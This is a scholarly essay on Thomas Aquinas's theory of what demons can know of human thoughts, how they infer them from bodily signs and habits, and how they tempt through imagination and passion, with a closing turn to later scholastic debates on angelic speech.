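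Aquinas's view that God creates each human soul directly raises another difficulty. If a lower cause could never know what a higher cause directly does, demons would know nothing about human souls. Yet Aquinas says that demons see what a soul is better than we do. He could answer that God gave the angels a form by which to know human souls but no forms of particular choices. That answer would rely again on the argument of *On Truth*.

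That argument gives a better reason why ignorance of a cause might lead to ignorance of its effect. Sailors learned about the tides by watching them, but a demon does not learn by watching effects. It knows a thing only when the thing exists and matches one of the demon's forms.

By that rule a demon knows when the man gets up and walks to his neighbour's house, although he does so by his own will. But his thought is just as present as his walk. Aquinas could say that walking is a bodily movement, which a demon's forms can match, while the use of a form happens entirely in the intellect and will. In the *Summa* he speaks of what depends *only* on the will, and a walk also depends on the body. The demon would then miss the thought because its forms cannot match it, not simply because the cause is hidden. This is probably the strongest version of his argument, but it requires the premise about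 angels' forms that Casey could do little more than restate.

The will's freedom does not explain why no creature can read a thought directly. If Casey is right that no natural cause can move a free will, then nobody could predict a choice with certainty from natural causes, but someone might still see the choice once it was made. In the article of *On Evil* just before the one on thoughts, Aquinas says that we see with complete certainty that Socrates is sitting when he sits, and that our seeing this does not make it necessary. He uses this example to explain how God can know free acts without making them necessary. Likewise, a demon that saw the man choose to forgive would not make his choice any less free.

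Casey also compares thoughts with future events, which angels cannot know by nature either. He argues that if they could know both, the difference between creatures and their creator would disappear. But the man's thought already exists, unlike future events. And a demon that saw one thought would still be far from being God, since it would not have caused the thought and would know nothing of the future. Casey's argument is more persuasive to someone who already believes, with Jeremiah, that reading hearts belongs to God alone.

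Thoughts that nobody chooses are a problem for all three versions. Aquinas's conclusion in *On Evil* is about voluntary thought. In *On Truth*, he makes the broader claim that an angel can make us able to think something, but that we need an act of will to think it. Yet a clap of thunder makes people think of thunder whether they want to or not, and the man at supper may not have chosen to remember the insult. Reichberg also finds that Aquinas believed objects could compel attention. And people cannot decide to think about something unless they already have it in mind, so some thoughts must come before any decision to have them.

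If a demon caused the thunder, it could be almost certain what the man was thinking at that moment. Aquinas could call this inference from a cause, since the demon would know what it had done and how people usually react. He could also say that the man's will soon governs his thinking, because the man can keep thinking about the thunder or return to his supper. Evagrius had made a similar distinction between having a tempting thought and letting it linger. Aquinas's argument applies best to what a person does with a thought after it has come to him.

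## Aquinas on what a demon can infer from the body, character and past conduct

A demon cannot read a thought directly, so it has to infer the thought from its effects on the person's body, or from what the demon knows of his character and past. Aquinas thinks demons are very good at both kinds of inference.

### Faces and pulses

Aquinas says in *On Evil* that bodily signs are clearest when a thought arouses a passion. If the passion is strong, even slow-witted people notice it, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that frightened people turn pale and ashamed people blush. A milder passion may not show in the face, but a skilled doctor can detect it from the pulse. In *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, Aquinas adds that demons find out more than doctors because they can examine changes hidden deeper in the body.

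One objector quotes the biblical book of Sirach, which says that we know people by their appearance. He argues that if human beings can learn thoughts from a face, demons, who have a higher power of knowing, should see the thoughts themselves. Aquinas replies that demons still infer thoughts from their effects, and do it better than we do only because they are better at perceiving hidden signs.

Aquinas also addresses how a demon can notice a blush when it has no eyes. In the Latin text of *De malo*, he says that an angel perceives physical effects through the forms it has had since its creation, and can make conjectures from those effects. His example is learning that a man is God from seeing him raise the dead. That is a supernatural fact, but a demon could presumably infer shame from a red face in a similar way.

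The example also shows that demons can be badly mistaken. According to *Whether the demons' intellect is darkened*, they saw some effects of Christ's power but did not fully understand who he was. Aquinas argues that if they had known for certain, they would never have brought about his crucifixion.

Aquinas explains how physical signs work in an article on astrology, *Whether divination by the stars is unlawful?*. Some signs are effects of what they signify, as smoke is an effect of fire. Others share a cause with it. A rainbow can be a sign of fair weather because the same cause produces both. A blush is more like smoke, but the connection is even closer, because for Aquinas the bodily change is part of the passion. A blush therefore indicates shame but not its cause, so a demon that wants to know the man's thought must also infer what made him ashamed.

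### One sign, several causes

Another objector in *On Evil* points out that a face can turn red from anger or from shame. If demons had only such signs, he says, they could not know any thoughts, yet everyone agrees that they know some. Aquinas replies that signs of the same general kind can have many causes, but that particular signs differ in ways demons perceive better than we do. Two faces might look equally red to us, while a demon would notice that one had reddened faster or that the person's heart was beating differently.

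This might allow a demon to tell anger from shame, but not necessarily to know what the man was thinking. Aquinas says in *On Truth* that such signs reveal a thought only in general terms, because many different thoughts can bring the same joy or sorrow. Suppose the man at supper is ashamed. He may be thinking that he really did steal from his neighbour, that he shouted in front of his children, or that he was too frightened to answer back. If all three thoughts affect his blood in the same way, a demon could know everything about his blood and still not know which thought he had.

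Aquinas does not show that these thoughts would all affect the heart in the same way. An opponent could say that no two thoughts have the same effect on the heart, and that a demon would notice the difference. Aquinas has just said that demons notice differences we miss, so he can hardly object that this one would be too small. He could still say that thinking is not a bodily event, so the demon would be inferring the thought rather than seeing it. But if every thought had its own bodily sign, a demon that knew the signs would learn as much by inference as by reading minds.

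Aquinas believes that some thoughts leave no bodily sign. An objector in *On Truth* claims that every thought leaves a trace on the body, and Aquinas replies that only practical thinking moves the body in the way that passions do. He borrows from Aristotle the idea that merely considering what something is is like looking at it in a picture. A picture of a wolf, for example, does not make the heart pound. If a man is wondering how to define injustice, a demon may find nothing in his pulse, but if he is wondering how to get back at his neighbour, the demon will probably find a sign there.

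A geometer who has just proved a theorem may be visibly delighted. A demon could then tell that he was pleased, but not which theorem he had proved. Augustine had suggested that even calm thoughts leave signs in the body. On Aquinas's view, this could be true of a man's calm plan to visit Carthage, since a plan is practical, but the sign would not reveal which city he meant to visit.

### How signs add up

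Aquinas does not say how much a second or third sign would help, and he had no way to calculate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability in Medieval and Renaissance Philosophy* (2014), nobody treated probability as a number before the seventeenth century, when Pascal, Fermat and Huygens began to work out the chances in games. The calculation below is a modern illustration, and all its figures are invented.

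Suppose 1,000 men are in the same situation as the man at supper. From what happened earlier, a demon expects 60% of them to be angry and 40% to be ashamed. Half of the angry men and 80% of the ashamed men flush. Only 10% of the angry men lower their eyes, compared with 70% of the ashamed men. Among men who feel the same passion, those who flush are no more likely than the others to lower their eyes.

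| What the demon has noticed | Angry men | Ashamed men | Chance of shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| A flushed face | 300 | 320 | about 52% |
| A flushed face and lowered eyes | 30 | 224 | about 88% |

The flush makes shame slightly more likely than anger, but a demon guessing from it alone would do little better than chance. The lowered eyes help much more, because angry men seldom lower them.

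Medieval courts treated witnesses in a similar way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one eyewitness made a claim probable, while two who agreed gave what Aquinas calls probable certainty. He thought this was enough to act on, although it would occasionally lead to mistakes. Two witnesses are worth less if one is repeating what the other told him, and the same is true of bodily signs. If everyone who flushed also lowered his eyes, whatever he felt, the demon would learn nothing more from the lowered eyes, and the chance of shame would stay at 52%.

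A demon that knows someone's character should interpret his face differently from one that has never met him. Suppose the demon knows that this man is nearly always angry after an insult and hardly ever ashamed, so it initially puts the chance of anger at 90%. The same flush and lowered eyes would then raise the chance of shame only to about 55%.

The 88% is the probability that the man's passion was shame. If four different thoughts were equally likely to have caused it, each has a probability of only 22%. The demon would be fairly sure that he was ashamed, but if it guessed which thought was the cause, it would be wrong more than three times out of four.

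### Three kinds of future event

A demon may care more about what the man will do tomorrow than about what he is thinking now. In *On Evil* (question 16, article 7), Aquinas asks whether demons know the future, and says that only God knows future events in themselves, because they do not exist yet. He compares God to someone on a height who sees everybody on the road below at once, while a traveller on the road sees only the people ahead of him or close by.

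Creatures can know a future event only in its causes. Aquinas points out that this is knowledge of the present, since it means knowing what a cause is now inclined to do. How much it reveals about the future depends on the cause.

When nothing can prevent a cause from having its effect, the event is necessary. People can be certain the sun will rise tomorrow, and astronomers can predict an eclipse. Demons know such things with even greater certainty because they understand natural causes better.

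Other causes usually produce their effect, but something may prevent it. A doctor who understands an illness can say that the patient will probably recover. This is conjectural knowledge (*cognitio coniecturalis* in the Latin). In *Whether angels know the future?*, Aquinas says that doctors predict more reliably when they understand the causes of an illness more deeply, and that angels surpass us in the same way.

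Finally, some events are open either way, because their cause is no more inclined to produce them than not. A demon cannot predict such an event, since all anyone can know beforehand is that it will either happen or not.

An event that is usual in this sense happens more than half the time and also has a natural connection to its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristotle had this connection in mind when he spoke of what happens "for the most part", and that medieval Aristotelians probably did too. Aquinas says, for instance, that conception usually results in a healthy child, though something may obstruct the natural process. A demon that makes a good conjecture has understood what a thing tends to do, rather than merely counted how often it has done it.

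Aquinas also discusses an example from Aristotle. A man eats salty food, which makes him thirsty, so he goes out at night for a drink and somebody kills him. If every cause had to produce its effect, eating the salty food would have made his death inevitable. Aquinas denies that causes must produce their effects, because something can always intervene, as when someone pours water on burning wood. He adds that some things happen by chance. One man has a reason for digging a grave in a certain place and another had a reason for burying treasure there, but nothing caused the two to coincide.

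A demon that watched the man salting his meat could therefore be fairly confident that he would be thirsty, but much less confident that he would be killed. If each of the four steps followed from the one before it 80% of the time (another invented figure), he would be killed only about 41% of the time.

### Character and experience

In *On Truth* (question 8, article 12), Aquinas says that people's habits and temperaments allow others to conjecture what they will choose. Free choices seem open either way, since a man can strike his neighbour or leave him alone. Aquinas agrees that nobody can predict an effect by considering only a cause that is equally open to opposites. But an observer can also consider whatever inclines the cause to one side, such as a habit or temperament. If the man is hot-tempered and has often hit people who insulted him, a demon has good reason to expect him to strike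 if he is insulted again. He remains free to do otherwise, so the demon can be wrong.

Demons have also been watching people for a very long time. In *On Evil*, Aquinas says they cannot learn from natural causes what people will freely choose, but they know many such things by experience. An objector argues that this makes them all-knowing. The objector cites Ecclesiastes, which says there is nothing new under the sun, and reasons that because demons have lived through all the earlier ages, they must already have seen something like everything that will happen.

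Aquinas answers that future events resemble past ones in some respects but not in all, and that one future event may resemble several past events in different ways. Suppose that last year the man hit a stranger who called him a thief, but at Easter he made peace with his neighbour after a quarrel about a fence. Tonight's quarrel involves the same kind of insult as the first incident and the same person as the second. The demon remembers both but still has to decide which is the better guide to what the man will do. Philosophers now call this the reference class problem. A demon that has lived for thousands of years still faces it, because having more memories also means having more precedents to choose from.

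Aquinas says this uncertainty arises because matter is changeable. That explains well why some patients recover from a fever and others die of the same one, but the man's choice is also uncertain because his will is free. An argument on Aquinas's side of the question draws on Augustine's view that the demons did not foresee their own fall. They knew their own nature better than they know ours, but they still could not predict what they would choose.

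It is less clear how well a demon knows someone's character. In *On Evil*, Aquinas says that habits are qualities of the soul, so demons can know them better than they know thoughts, which depend on the will. But his explanation of temptation in *Whether to tempt is proper to the devil?* assumes that the devil cannot see which vice a person is prone to. Since a vice is a habit, a demon that can see habits should not need to tempt someone to discover whether he is greedy.

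One way to reconcile the two passages is to say that you can know each of someone's habits without knowing how he will behave when they conflict. The man may have both a quick temper and a long practice of forgiving people, and it may take a real insult to show which is stronger. The article on temptation gives this some support, since Aquinas says there that one can learn what sort of man someone is by seeing whether he follows or resists his bodily desires, and how much he cares about worldly success and misfortune. Past conduct would then be the best evidence of character, and temptation would be a way of getting more of that evidence, as it was for Cassian's thieves.

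This does not quite fit what Aquinas wrote, since he says that only God knows the disposition itself. He may have put the point too strongly in the *Summa*. His other remarks suggest that demons know a good deal about people's dispositions and use temptation to learn the rest.

### Why forecasts about crowds succeed

An objector in *Whether the heavenly bodies are the cause of human actions?* claims that astrologers often correctly predict wars and other human affairs, and Aquinas does not dispute it. He believes that the stars and planets affect human bodies, including the organs of imagination and passion, and so make people more inclined to act in certain ways. The stars cannot act directly on the will, which can always resist a passion, but most people follow their passions and only a few are wise enough to resist. Astrologers themselves had a saying that the wise man is stronger than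 the stars. Their predictions are therefore right in most cases, especially when stated in general terms, but they cannot be sure what a particular person will do.

In *Whether divination by the stars is unlawful?*, Aquinas says that astrologers are especially good at predicting public events that depend on large numbers of people. He suspects that demons sometimes help them predict correctly in order to deceive their clients. He accepts forecasting rain or drought from the stars, but he considers it superstitious to claim to know for certain in this way what people will do.

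Aquinas also reasons about large numbers elsewhere. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that there are so many believers that plenty of them will probably be willing to support people they revere for their virtue. He was confident that enough of them would give money, though he could not have said which ones.

A second invented calculation shows how much more accurate a forecast about a large group can be than one about a single person. Suppose that 70% of people who are as angry as the man at supper act on their anger. A demon that predicts he will do so has a 30% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that 10,000 people in a large city are equally angry and that each decides independently. The demon should expect 7,000 of them to act. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from 7,000, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.7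 × 0.3, or about 46. The total will fall within about 92 of 7,000 roughly 95% of the time. The demon could thus predict the total to within about 1% and still have a 30% chance of being wrong about the man at supper.

According to Aquinas, most forecasts about angry people come true because most people give in to anger. The calculation also shows that the number who give in hardly varies in a large group, because the people who unexpectedly keep their temper roughly balance those who unexpectedly lose it.

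The result depends on people deciding separately, and people in angry crowds often do not. If a preacher calms the city on half of such occasions, and 50% of people act when he does and 90% when he does not, the average is still 70%. But the number who act will be close to 5,000 or 9,000, and almost never close to 7,000. To predict which of the two, a demon would need to know whether the preacher would speak, which depends on one man's free choice.

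### How much privacy this leaves

How much a person can hide from demons depends a good deal on what he is thinking about. If he is considering a question calmly, with no plan to act on it, his body may show no sign of it. When he is angry or ashamed, a demon will probably know it, though it may not know why. His settled habits and whatever he does regularly are harder to hide.

The demon can also combine these kinds of evidence. The man in the example was probably ashamed, and four different thoughts could explain his shame. If the demon had once watched him steal from this same neighbour, it might attribute 70% of the chance of shame to the theft, instead of 25%. It would then put the chance that he was thinking about the theft at about 62%, up from 22%. Further evidence could raise it more. Aquinas's argument against direct reading shows only that the demon would never see the thought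 itself, and sets no limit on how probable such a conjecture can become.

This gives little protection in most cases. A tempter does not need certainty, and loses little if one temptation fails. Someone who always gives in to the same vice is easy to tempt, even though his thoughts are hidden in Aquinas's sense. The difference matters most when a person does something out of character. If the hot-tempered man silently decides during supper to forgive his neighbour, a demon relying on his past will expect a fight. It may notice his pulse slowing, but he could also be calm because he has decided on revenge.

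Aquinas's wise man, who controls his passions, is better protected because his face and pulse reveal less, but his conduct may still be easy to predict. If he has forgiven every insult for forty years, a demon can be fairly sure that he will forgive the next one, though knowing this will not help the demon make him angry.

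## Aquinas on how a demon tempts through imagination and passion

Aquinas holds that demons can directly affect the physical world only by moving things from place to place. In *On Evil* (question 16, article 10), he argues that a mind without a body can do this because a change of place is the slightest change a body can undergo. A stone carried across a field keeps its size, colour and nature. Demons cannot give matter a new form at will, though they can gather natural ingredients and let those produce the change, as a farmer does with seed. Their strength is also limited, so they could move part of the earth but not the whole of it.

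A demon can tempt people by shifting the fluids in their bodies, because imagination and passion both depend on bodily organs. These shifts can change what a person pictures and feels, and so influence what he thinks and chooses.

### Bringing up images

In the physiology that Aquinas accepted, the body contains humours, which are fluids such as blood and bile, and "spirits", which are fine vapours, not angels. The spirits preserve traces of what a person has sensed. Aristotle had used this idea to explain dreams. When an animal falls asleep, a lot of blood sinks towards the organ of sensation and carries these traces with it. They stir the organ, and the animal seems to see things that are not there. In article 11, Aquinas says that a demon can move the fluids in the same way, whether a person is asleep or awake.

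People do something similar when they call a face to mind. According to *On Evil* (question 3, article 4), they stir their own spirits and humours to draw out the stored image. So a demon could make the man at supper picture his neighbour's sneer just as he might have remembered it himself. This would not hurt, because the demon moves fluids and does not cut into the organ. The man might also not know that anyone had interfered. Aquinas says in the *Summa* question *The action of the angels on man* that people do not always know when an angel is enlightening them, and the same is presumably true when a demon shows them images.

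Augustine suggested that in a vision the soul might see images it already had, new images that appeared in it, or images inside another spirit. Aquinas rejects the last explanation because nobody in this life can look into an immaterial mind. He also denies that the images can be new, since a demon cannot put new forms into a bodily organ. The demon must therefore use what the person has already sensed.

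An objector says that demons could then show people only familiar things, although Augustine says that they show unfamiliar ones too. Aquinas replies that a picture can be new even if its parts are familiar. A demon can put together the golden mountain mentioned earlier for anyone who has seen both gold and a mountain. But it cannot make a person born blind imagine colours or a person born deaf imagine sounds. The man at supper has seen his neighbour and has seen men laughing in a tavern, so a demon could show him the neighbour making a whole tavern laugh at him, though this never happened.

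Aquinas compares the stored images to seeds hidden in the sense organs, and says that the demon knows their power. The *Summa* leaves it unclear whether an angel can see the images that a person forms on purpose. Here Aquinas seems to assume that a demon knows at least which images are stored.

In their study of demons and sensory illusion, *I demoni e l'illusione dei sensi nel secolo XIII*, Faes de Mottoni and Suarez-Nani find much the same limits in Bonaventure, a Franciscan theologian of Aquinas's time. Like Aquinas, he held that demons create nothing and work only with appearances, and he denied that they could make the blind dream of colours. He thought that they very often make people mistake an image for a real thing, and often make a real thing look different from what it is. He was less sure that they could hide something in plain view.

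Another objector in *On Evil* doubts that bringing up an image would be enough. A person can have an intelligible form in the intellect without thinking of it, so an image might reach the organ of imagination and go unnoticed. The person would have to pay attention to notice it. Attention depends on desire, and a demon that controlled people's desires could force them to sin.

Aquinas replies that there are two kinds of attention. One belongs to the will, which has no bodily organ and which no demon can control. The other belongs to sensory desire, which has an organ, so a demon can direct it by changing the body. Animals picture things they remember through this second kind, without deciding to. Images therefore lack the protection Aquinas claims for thoughts. A demon can make the man picture his neighbour's sneer whether he wants to or not, although Aquinas holds that the man uses the form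 of injustice only when he chooses.

### Stirring a passion

Aquinas holds that each passion involves a particular movement of the heart and the spirits. In the *Summa*'s question on the devil, he infers that a demon can help cause a passion by helping cause that movement. *On Evil* also describes a milder effect, in which a demon shifts someone's humours and makes him readier to lose his temper, even if nobody has provoked him yet.

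Images and passions reinforce each other. Aristotle observed that even a slight likeness makes a lover think of the person he loves. Aquinas concludes that someone moved by a passion notices a matching image more easily and dwells on it longer, and that demons therefore use people's conduct to learn which passions affect them most. *Whether witches can sway the minds of men to love or hatred*, part of a later handbook for witch-hunters, discusses whether devils could stir up such feelings through witches.

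Demons can also affect the outward senses. Aquinas mentions a sick man who has so much bile on his tongue that everything tastes bitter, and he thinks an angel or demon could produce similar changes. In *On Evil*, he accepts that a demon could by the same reasoning interfere with digestion, but remarks that speeding it up or slowing it down would be of little use to the demon.

### What a demon can do to the intellect

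The intellect has no organ, so a demon cannot reach it by moving fluids. In article 12 of question 16, Aquinas explains how a demon can still influence what people understand. Understanding requires both intelligible forms and a kind of inner light, by which a person judges what he has grasped.

A good angel can strengthen this light, as a stronger power helps a weaker one, and the person then judges better. A demon has the same nature and could do this too, but never chooses to, because a person who judges better is harder to deceive.

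Neither good angels nor demons put forms directly into a human intellect. They can use outward signs, as human teachers do, or arrange the images in a person's imagination so that he grasps something from them. Aquinas compares this to someone explaining a profound idea in a way that suits his listeners.

A demon arranges images either to move a person to pride or some other sin through what he grasps, or to lead him into a doubt he cannot resolve and from there into error. Augustine wrote that the devil fills the passages of the understanding with a kind of fog.

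A demon can mislead people without showing them anything false. Aquinas says it uses even the truths it reveals to lead them to falsehood. Suppose the neighbour has apologised. A demon might remind the man of three times the neighbour lied to him, and of none of the many times he kept his word. All three memories are accurate, but the man begins to wonder whether the apology was sincere, cannot settle the question, and finally decides it was a trick.

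Good angels can also leave people with a mistaken idea. Aquinas says that an angel sometimes shows someone images without explaining them, as Christ did with the parables he told to crowds, and that any mistake is then the fault of the person's own intellect. A person therefore could not tell from the images alone whether they came from an angel or a demon. The two differ in what they want him to believe, and only the angel ever helps him judge what he sees.

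Aquinas is less consistent about whether a demon can cause a thought. In the *Summa* he says that a demon cannot put a thought into the mind from within, because thinking is subject to the will, and can only kindle thoughts by persuading people or arousing their passions. In *On Evil* (question 3, article 3), an objector argues that the devil can cause thoughts through the bodily organ on which some thinking depends, and so can cause sin. Aquinas does not dispute that the devil can cause thoughts. He replies that people sin only if they let a thought incline them to evil or draw them away from good, and that this depends on their will. This answer is easier to defend, since a man who suddenly pictures his neighbour's sneer will probably think about his neighbour.

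### Why persuasion does not compel

A loaf of bread on a table can make a man want to eat. Someone else may have put it there, or may tell him how good it is. The devil can tempt people in both these ways. He can also arouse a passion, in this case by making the man hungrier, but none of these influences makes him decide to eat.

*On Evil* argues that the devil can prompt a sin but cannot complete it. When a cause completes an effect, the effect follows at once, but it does not when someone only advises an action, commands it or prepares the way for it. Aquinas allows that the devil can even give orders to people who have openly submitted to him, but they still have to decide to obey. *The assaults of the demons* compares the devil to a man who dries wood that later burns. The devil persuaded the first human beings to sin, which left everyone more inclined to it. In that sense he has a part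 in every sin, though he does not suggest each one. Origen had pointed out that even without the devil, people would still desire food and sex and could sin through those desires.

Aquinas also has to show that no object is attractive enough to compel the will by itself. In *On Evil*, he compares the will with the intellect. Someone who understands a proof cannot help accepting its conclusion, because he sees that it follows from principles he cannot doubt. The will is bound in this way only to happiness and to whatever seems indispensable to it. A person can be happy without any particular good that someone offers him. Nobody can be happy without God, but in this life people do not see God as he is, so even he does not attract them irresistibly.

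In *The manner in which the will is moved*, Aquinas adds that every good except happiness lacks something. Revenge might give the man satisfaction, but it would not give him peace with his neighbour, and he can reject it by considering what it lacks. He can also refuse to think about it. So even a demon that knew every argument for revenge and presented each one perfectly could not force him to choose it.

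This argument shows that the tempted person can refuse, but not that he is likely to. It also assumes that he can turn his mind to other things, which a demon can make difficult by repeatedly bringing up the same image.

Aquinas argues in the *Summa* that only God can move the will from within, because an act of will is an inclination towards what a person wants, and God gives the will its power to incline. An angel can change what attracts a person, but God can change the attraction itself. Since God does not cause sin, Aquinas concludes in *On Evil* that only a person's own will directly causes their sin.

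### How anger bends a judgement

In discussing passion and sin in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a passion can influence the will indirectly, partly by distraction. All of a person's powers belong to one soul, and when one of them is working hard, the others have less attention. A furious man has little attention left for deliberating. Passion also affects his judgement, much as the state of the tongue affects how food tastes. It keeps his imagination fixed on what angered him, his reason tends to judge accordingly, and his will tends to follow his reason.

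Socrates thought that nobody acts against what he knows. Aquinas considers this partly right, because people never want anything unless it seems good to them in some way. But experience shows that they often do what they know to be wrong. He explains this with Aristotle's idea that a weak-willed person has four propositions in mind. Applied to the man at supper, they might be:

1. Nobody should take revenge.
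2. Hitting my neighbour would be revenge.
3. An insult deserves an answer.
4. My neighbour insulted me.

If the man reasons from the first two premises, he stays at home. But anger keeps him from using them, so he reasons from the other two. He has not forgotten that revenge is wrong and may even say so aloud, but Aquinas compares him to a drunk man who says something profound without being able to judge what it means.

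By arousing a man's passions, a demon gains some influence over how he uses the forms in his mind, though it cannot observe that use directly. If the demon makes him angry enough, he can find it hard to use the belief that would stop him.

### From the image to the blow

Suppose a demon wants a man at supper to go out and attack his neighbour. It begins by moving the man's spirits and humours until he pictures people in the tavern laughing at him. Aquinas says in *Of That Which Moves The Will* that imagining something does not stir desire unless one also perceives it as suitable or harmful. This image can stir the man because he perceives the laughter as humiliating. He could not stop the image from appearing, but he can still turn his mind to something else.

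If the man keeps looking at it, his blood heats and he becomes angry. According to Aquinas, the will cannot prevent such feelings from arising, but it can refuse to go along with them. The man may be unable to calm down at once, but he can still hold himself in check.

Next, revenge begins to look reasonable to him. He can resist by thinking about something else, or by asking what will happen to his family if he kills someone. In *On Evil*, Aquinas says that a person's own deliberation determines his choice, and that no outside agent has to determine it.

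If the will tends to follow reason's judgement, and anger has already distorted that judgement, the will seems bound to go wrong. Aquinas answers that a passion does not always take over the whole mind. As long as part of the man's reason is free, his anger makes revenge look good to him while what he knows makes it look bad, and he can follow either view. This does not explain why one man follows the better view while another, equally angry, does not. Aquinas would presumably say that the explanation ends with each man's will.

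If the man consents, the decision is his own, because the demon has worked only on the remote causes of the act. In *Of The Causes Of Sin, In General*, Aquinas calls sensation and sensory desire the remote causes of a human act within the person, and reason and will the immediate ones. The man still has to walk to his neighbour's house, which gives him time to change his mind. Aquinas says in the *Summa* that the limbs do not act unless reason agrees, and that deliberate consent is not sudden, so reason can intervene. If it doesn't, the sin can be mortal, meaning that it turns the person away from God, and Aquinas adds that many murders happen in this way.

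Some guilt may arise earlier. *The First Movements of the Sensitive Appetite*, an article on another part of *On Evil*, reports that Aquinas finds venial (less serious) sin in sensory desire when it moves without a command from reason and will. That seems harsh if a demon caused the movement, but elsewhere in *On Evil* Aquinas says that a desire caused by a bodily change is not sinful if reason actively resists it. So the man at supper would be innocent of his first flash of anger if he resisted it, but perhaps not if he let it continue for a moment.

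### When reason stops working

A tempted man can refuse while his reason is working, but Aquinas believes a demon can stop it from working. He thinks this happens in possessed people, and compares their state to sleep, drunkenness and frenzy.

Aquinas explains in *On Evil* how a demon can make a person lose touch with reality. If someone crosses his fingers and touches a single object, it can feel like two, but he can see that there is only one. Images in the mind can deceive people in the same way unless the senses or reason correct them. If a demon disturbs the inner senses so badly that reason cannot work, and also dulls the outward senses, the person takes the images for real things. A man at supper might think he sees his neighbour coming at him with an axe, and kill the neighbour.

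In the *Summa*, Aquinas says the devil can force someone to do what would normally be a sin, but cannot force anyone to sin. A person can resist temptation only with reason, so someone whose reason cannot work is not responsible for what he does. *On Evil* compares such a person to an animal, which also does no wrong when it kills.

A demon can therefore use a possessed man to kill his neighbour, but it cannot make him guilty of the killing. The claim that no demon can compel sin is largely true by definition, since Aquinas counts an act as a sin only if it is voluntary. He also claims that the will remains free as long as reason is working, which depends on his argument that no particular good can compel the will.

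Aquinas overstates his claim when he writes that a failure of reason to resist "is not in the devil's power". He has just said that the devil can stop reason from working altogether, in which case it does not resist. He must mean that the devil cannot make reason give in while it is still able to resist.

In the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a passion excuses a person completely only if it takes away the use of reason altogether. A passion that leaves him some use of reason makes the sin smaller, because he is acting less of his own accord. Aquinas describes the extremes clearly but offers no way to tell a man who could barely control himself from one who could not control himself at all.

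This also limits what a demon can achieve by force. If the man stays calm, he will probably refuse. Anger makes him more likely to consent but lessens his sin, and if he is so angry that he loses his reason, he does not sin at all. A demon that wanted him to be guilty would therefore have a reason to stop short of possession, though Aquinas does not draw this conclusion. He does say that a strong decision can itself arouse a passion, and that such a passion is a sign of a graver sin. On this view, the demon would do best if the man chose revenge first and his decision then made him angry.

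Aquinas does not always excuse someone who has lost his reason. In his view, someone who gets drunk on purpose does voluntarily whatever he then does because he is drunk. The same is true of a man who goes mad with anger he brought on himself. So instead of overpowering a man's reason, a demon could tempt him, while he was still in control, to brood over an insult until he lost control, and the man would be guilty of what followed.

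### What God permits

According to Aquinas, demons can stop people's reason from working, but God does not always allow them to. Following Augustine, he says that demons have the natural power to do many things that God forbids. God's restraint, rather than the strength of their own will, therefore keeps most people from possession.

In *The assaults of the demons*, Aquinas says that demons attack people out of envy and pride, and that God turns the attack to some good. Sometimes God only permits the attack. At other times he sends a demon to punish someone, as he sent a lying spirit to King Ahab, though even then the demon acts from hatred.

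Aquinas considers the objection that the fight is unfair because people are weak and ignorant while demons are strong and cunning. He accepts the description but says that God's grace, with some help from the good angels, makes up for the difference. He quotes the prophet Elisha, who told his frightened servant that there were more on their side than on the enemy's. Another objection is that the body and the world already tempt people enough to test them. Aquinas agrees that these would be enough for human weakness, but says that they do not satisfy the demons' malice, and that God still makes the demons' attacks contribute to the glory of those he has chosen.

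These answers may explain why God lets a demon tempt someone who can become better by resisting. They explain less well why he would let a demon take away a man's reason and make him kill his neighbour, since the man cannot gain merit by resisting and the neighbour had no part in the contest. Aquinas could say that God was punishing one of them, but that would not cover a case in which neither deserved punishment.

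Aquinas also thinks God limits how long a temptation lasts. He considers it likely that a demon that has lost to someone must leave that person alone for a while. One reason is God's mercy towards human weakness. Another, which he takes from Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, is that the devil is afraid to persist because he dislikes being beaten so often. The man at supper might therefore get some peace by refusing repeatedly, but it might not last. Aquinas quotes the unclean spirit in Matthew's gospel, who says he will go back to the house he left.

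## Later scholastic disagreement, and its use in trials and spiritual direction

Aquinas thought that God restrains demons from possessing most people, but that even without this restraint no creature could read a thought, because thoughts depend on the will. Within about fifty years of his death, two Franciscans, John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham, argued that angels could see our thoughts if God did not prevent it. Much of this debate took place in discussions of how angels talk to one another.

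### Why angels would need to speak

The Bible mentions the tongues of angels, so theologians accepted that angels speak. An objector in *The Speech Of The Angels* doubts that they need to. He argues that speech reveals what is hidden in a mind, but an angel has no body to hide its thoughts and so has nothing to reveal. To answer him, a theologian had to explain either how an angel can keep a thought to itself or why it would speak if it can't. The answer also mattered for human beings, because the body alone can't hide their thoughts from an angel.

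Rosier-Catach's *La locutio angelica dans la scolastique médiévale* (2017) compares the answers. She points out that the body is a privilege as well as an obstacle, because it lets people keep secrets, and that the theologians wanted angels to have secrets too. The philosopher Claude Panaccio, quoted in Paiva's *Fala e comunicação em João Duns Escoto* (2016), thinks that writers after Aquinas were mainly applying their general views about thought and language to angels, not solving a theological problem.

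Aquinas said that an angel needs one act of will to think of something and another to direct the thought to someone else. Giles of Rome, a theologian of the next generation, agreed that angels cannot see one another's acts of will, but thought this made Aquinas's account of angelic speech unworkable. If Gabriel directs a thought to Michael by an act of will that Michael cannot see, Michael cannot know that the thought is meant for him. Giles concluded that the speaker must also express the thought in some form that the hearer can recognise. An angel needs no such expression when it talks to itself or to God, who already knows its will.

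According to Rosier-Catach, Giles also thought that one angel can see that another is thinking about a bird, but not which bird. He added that knowing something so generally is almost the same as not knowing it. That seems doubtful, because a demon that could see even the general topic of a human thought would know that the man at supper was thinking about theft and not about bread. He may have only one theft to think about, in which case the general topic would be enough to identify it.

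Giles did not go that far with human beings. He said that an angel learns a man's thoughts only if the man expresses them or his body reveals them. If a man turns pale, for example, the angel understands that he is frightened and wants to run. Giles counted this as a kind of speech, which stretches the word, since people don't choose to turn pale.

Henry of Ghent, who taught in Paris at the same time, held that all angels have the same general knowledge, but that God reveals particular facts to one angel that the others do not know and cannot see in its mind. This explains why angels have something to tell each other. It helps less to explain why a demon could not see what the man at supper is thinking, since nobody revealed those thoughts to the man.

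### Scotus and Ockham

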